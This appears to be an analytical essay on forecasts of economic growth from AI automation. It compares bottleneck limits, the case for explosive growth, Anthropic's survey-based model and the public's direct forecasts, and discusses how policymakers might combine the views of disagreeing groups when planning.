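Suppose AI takes over 28% of working hours at no cost, which is the share that American workers expect it to be able to cover by 2030. Everyone who did that work moves to the other 72%. Tasks that used to get 72 hours out of every 100 now get all 100, so people can do 100 ÷ 72, or 1.39, times as much of them. If the economy needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, total output can rise only that far, however much AI produces. For any share s of working hours, the limit is:

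output ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its former level

This table shows the limit for three values of s, and how much growth it would add if the economy reached it in four or twenty years:

| Share of hours AI takes over | Highest possible output | Extra growth a year, over 4 years | Extra growth a year, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (US workers' average) | 1.39 times | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| 75% (Anthropic staff's average) | 4 times | 41% | 7.2% |
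| 95% | 20 times | 111% | 16% |

Going from 75% to 95% raises the limit fivefold, more than going from 28% to 75% does. Someone who expects AI to do most work should therefore have a very different growth forecast from someone who expects it to do nearly all work, even though their views may sound alike.

The limit also depends on how easily buyers can replace one kind of work with another. Korinek and colleagues assume that if one kind becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about 5% more of it relative to the other. Under that assumption, the limit is the square of the one above, or 1.9 times for 28% and 16 times for 75%. Estimates of this flexibility vary widely, and some economists think it is even lower than Korinek and colleagues assume.

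Real gains would probably be much smaller than these limits, partly because people may not use AI for every task it can do. The typical American adult expects them to use it for only 40% of those tasks. At that rate, the 28% falls to about 11%, and output can rise to at most 1.13 times its starting level.

Workers who lose tasks to AI also have to find other work. If an insurer's AI takes over the work of 28 of its 100 employees and they all stay unemployed, the country produces only as much insurance as before. Even those who find work need equipment. If a hospital hires former office workers as nurses, they won't be of much use without more wards and beds. By a standard rule of thumb, 13% more labour raises output by only about 7% if labour earns 60% of income and the amount of capital doesn't change.

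Allowing for limited adoption and a fixed amount of capital lowers the limit from 39% to about 7%. Over four years, that is a little under 2% a year, even if nobody is unemployed for long and AI costs nothing.

### The case for explosive growth

Each of these limits caps output, so growth returns to normal once the economy reaches that cap. For growth to stay at 30% a year, something has to keep compounding. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the number of workers could keep compounding if AI could replace human labour broadly.

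Companies can build more machines today, but they still need people to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. If an AI system can do a person's whole job, a company can invest its earnings in more AI workers. Suppose each AI worker, including its chips and any robot body, costs $10,000, does $20,000 worth of work a year and lasts five years. If the owners reinvest a quarter of the output, they can buy half of a new AI worker for each existing one every year. A fifth of the existing ones wear out each year, so the number of AI workers grows by 30% a year, and output grows at the same rate.

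This growth needs no new inventions, but it depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. If each one cost $20,000, their number would grow by only 5% a year. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find across a range of models that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines.

Research could speed up growth further. Twice as many workers, factories and farms can produce about twice as much using existing methods. If some of the extra workers are researchers who find better methods, output more than doubles. The larger economy can then support even more AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect growth to surge for a while if AI takes over a lot of work within a few years.

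However, ideas get harder to find. With Korinek and colleagues' figures, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort eventually makes workers only about 2.2 times as productive, and most of this gain takes decades. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not be enough to transform growth if people still had to do much of the production.

The most common reply to the explosive growth argument is that bottlenecks would hold growth back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but growth remains slow because people's own work improves slowly. For example, if every new drug needs a doctor to observe patients for three years, a million AI chemists can't get one approved in a month. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a model in which growth can become explosive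 despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

This disagreement is partly about whether people will remain essential. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a future in which AI does some essential tasks but not others. Output rises greatly during the transition, then scarce human work limits it again. If AI can do every essential task, growth probably speeds up until physical capital, such as factories and power plants, limits it.

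Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They take regulation and physical bottlenecks more seriously, since governments could restrict AI or builders could run short of power and materials. They give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. A person who accepts their whole argument but doubts that anyone will develop such AI would give explosive growth lower odds.

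Acemoglu's calculation can't produce such growth because it covers only savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the biggest problem with his paper and argues that even modest changes in how scientists use computing could double productivity growth. This is a fair objection to using 0.07% as a forecast of everything AI might do, but it matters much less for a ten-year estimate if new ideas take decades to spread through the economy.

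### How Anthropic's model turns answers into growth

Korinek and colleagues use much the same multiplication as Acemoglu, but include more of what happens next. Their approximate formula for the gain in total factor productivity is:

labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

In the "substantial" scenario for 2030, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which means that people or machines do the task 57% more productively.

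In that scenario, output rises by 8.3%, much more than productivity does. AI shifts work from people to computers, so companies invest more and the country's capital grows by about 14%. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital adds roughly another five percentage points to output. Acemoglu's 0.71% covers only productivity, so comparing it directly with an output forecast exaggerates the disagreement.

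| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Typical US adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% | 44% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% | 47% |
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |
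| Growth rate in 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 5.3% |

The last column comes from the August survey of American adults. Each respondent's answers go through the model separately, and the table gives the medians. The 8.6% is slightly lower than the 10% on Anthropic's website, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* gives growth of 5.4% rather than 5.3%. These differences are too small to matter here.

People's views vary widely around the medians. A quarter of the adults gave answers that imply growth of about 3% or less, and another quarter gave answers that imply 10% or more. About 30% expect AI to save no time, even on a task that suits it.

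The typical staff member's answers imply growth of 17.1%, which is faster than in Anthropic's own extreme scenario. Fortune reports that Moll and Imas point out that "10 times richer in 15 years" means growth of 16.6% a year. But the staff's figure covers only one year, not the following 14. In the model, AI affects only knowledge work, so growth would slow once AI had taken over most of that work, unless AI kept getting much more productive.

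The gap between 5.4% and 17.1% comes mostly from beliefs about time savings, even though the two groups disagree strongly about Nobel-level discoveries. In their model, Korinek and colleagues count how many of eight listed tasks a person expects AI to master, then convert that count into a share of knowledge work. Mastering all eight counts as 95% of knowledge work, or 59% of all work. The typical adult expects AI to master six, which counts as 44% of all work, so expecting all eight raises the share by only about a third.

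Time savings have no such low limit. The typical adult's answer implies that people work about 1.55 times as fast with AI, while most staff say at least four times as fast. The formula uses the logarithm of this speedup, which is more than three times as large for the staff. Replacing only the typical adult's speedup with the staff's raises the adult's productivity gain in the approximate formula from about 5% to nearly 15%. Assuming instead that AI has all eight abilities raises it to only about 6%.

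The most important question for growth may therefore be whether Anthropic's fourfold savings would also occur in a hospital's billing office or a small law firm. Randomised trials in ordinary workplaces could measure this now.

The forecasts also depend on assumptions in the model that neither group chose. In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI. That figure would fall to 21% if companies found it much harder to add capital, and rise to 43% if they could add as much as they wanted at the usual cost. Korinek and colleagues also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which could raise growth, and financial crises, which could reduce it.

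They also give research a very small role. In the model, AI adds to the research budget only by making the economy larger, and better research doesn't lead to better AI. Even in the extreme scenario, new ideas make workers only 0.6% more productive by 2030. Anthropic reports that more than one of the economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

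### Why people give a much lower number when asked directly

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.4%, compared with the 5.4% implied by the answers to Anthropic's survey. More than half of this gap comes from comparing different periods. Anthropic's figure is for growth during the year before January 2030, when AI's effect is largest, while Karger and colleagues asked for the average from 2025 to 2029.

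Anthropic's figure can be converted to average growth over the same five years. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would make the economy about 10% larger. If AI adds another 8.6%, the economy ends up about 20% larger, which is average growth of 3.7% a year. This conversion shrinks the gap from 3.0 percentage points to 1.3.

The way Korinek and colleagues convert answers about capability into a share of work probably explains some of the rest. They treat the typical adult's answers as meaning that AI could affect 44% of all work, but workers in the same survey expected it to be able to cover only 28% of their own hours on average. Using 28% would reduce AI's contribution to output from 8.6% to roughly 5.5%, and average growth to about 3.1%. People may underestimate what AI could do in their own jobs, or AI that can run a small online business may still be unable to do most of what an office manager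 does.

The calculation also covers only the 3,259 adults who answered every question it uses, out of about 5,500 who were asked about 2030. People with no opinion about AI may expect less from it, so the true figure for the public may be lower.

The effect of the difference in dates is harder to judge. Karger and colleagues finished their survey in February, and Anthropic ran its survey in August, after several more capable models had come out. When Anthropic repeated its survey in September, implied growth rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%, so opinion wasn't changing quickly by then, though it could have changed more in the spring.

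Different beliefs about AI probably don't fully explain the differences in growth forecasts. Even when Karger and colleagues asked the public to assume rapid progress, the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was only 3.5%. The model gives a slightly higher figure, 3.7%, from the typical adult's much milder expectations in Anthropic's survey. People evidently don't forecast growth from AI's abilities the way the model does.

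They may never have tried to. Karger and colleagues displayed historical growth rates, which would also make a forecast of about 2% seem natural.

The direct forecasts could also be more accurate than the model's. Someone who forecasts 2.4% growth may be allowing for a recession, a trade war or government restrictions on AI, which Anthropic's calculation leaves out. A better survey would ask the same people both kinds of question, show them the growth rate their answers imply, and let them revise whichever answer they trust less. The implied forecasts would look too high if most people lowered their estimates of time savings, and the direct ones would look too low if most raised their growth forecasts.

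### What to do when groups disagree

Averaging growth forecasts from groups this far apart is misleading. The economists' 2.5% and the 17.1% implied by the staff's answers average 9.8%, a rate that few people in either group may expect. The two figures also cover different periods.

It makes more sense to combine probabilities for a clearly defined event. Suppose economists see a 2% chance that growth will exceed 10% in at least one year before 2035, and AI company staff see a 50% chance. Reasonable ways of combining these invented figures give very different answers:

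| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Give each group equal weight | 26% |
| Average the odds instead (geometric mean) | 12.5% |
| Give economists 90% of the weight | 6.8% |
| Count every person equally, with 69 economists and 1,334 staff | 48% |

The last method is the hardest to defend. It gives the staff 95% of the weight only because Anthropic surveyed more people, and the staff's 1,334 opinions aren't independent, since they share an employer and much of the same evidence. Averaging the odds gives the high forecast less weight here because a 2% probability is a much more confident claim than a 50% one.

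Weighting groups by their past accuracy would be better if the groups had comparable records. Experts on AI have forecast its abilities better than superforecasters have, but nobody has much of a record of forecasting AI's effect on growth. A forecaster can instead take each input from whoever has the best evidence for it. AI company staff might estimate what AI will be able to do, surveys of firms could inform the estimate of how widely people will use it, and field trials could measure the savings per task.

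For example, the forecaster might accept that AI will master all eight tasks on Anthropic's list by 2030, which together count as 59% of all work, and assume that people use it for 40% of that work, with a productivity gain of 42%, in line with trials. Total factor productivity would then rise by about 5% by 2030, compared with 3% in the substantial scenario and 13% in the extreme one. She would have to revise the estimate whenever new trials found larger savings. Her inputs also might not be independent, since firms will probably use AI more if it saves them more.

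Policymakers can often plan without a single forecast. Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* recommends planning for several scenarios because the pace of AI progress is so uncertain. Korinek and Donghyun Suh compared an economy in which automation continues gradually with others in which transformative AI arrives in five or twenty years. The scenarios in Anthropic's model have no probabilities, so a government that uses them still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for each.

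Some preparations are worthwhile under almost any of the combined probabilities above. Suppose a government could spend $2 billion now on a system for paying emergency income support quickly. Without it, delayed payments would cause $100 billion of avoidable harm if growth and job losses were extreme. The system is worth building if the chance of such an emergency is above 2%, so officials who put the chance at 6.8% can support it, as can those who put it at 48%.

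Other decisions require much more confidence. A government that borrowed heavily because it expected growth of 15% would face a serious debt problem if growth stayed at 2%. Even officials who thought fast growth as likely as not should hesitate to borrow on that basis. They could instead plan the budget around ordinary growth and agree in advance how to use any extra tax revenue.

In the extreme scenario, keeping knowledge workers' total income at the level it would have reached without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the country would still be more than 20% richer than without AI, so it could afford the transfers, but Congress would have to agree on how to collect and distribute the money.

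Governments may get some warning. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), though other economic shocks could hide the early signs. Growth figures will help little at first, because the three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Officials could learn more, sooner, by tracking how much work people do with AI, how much time it saves in ordinary workplaces, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs.
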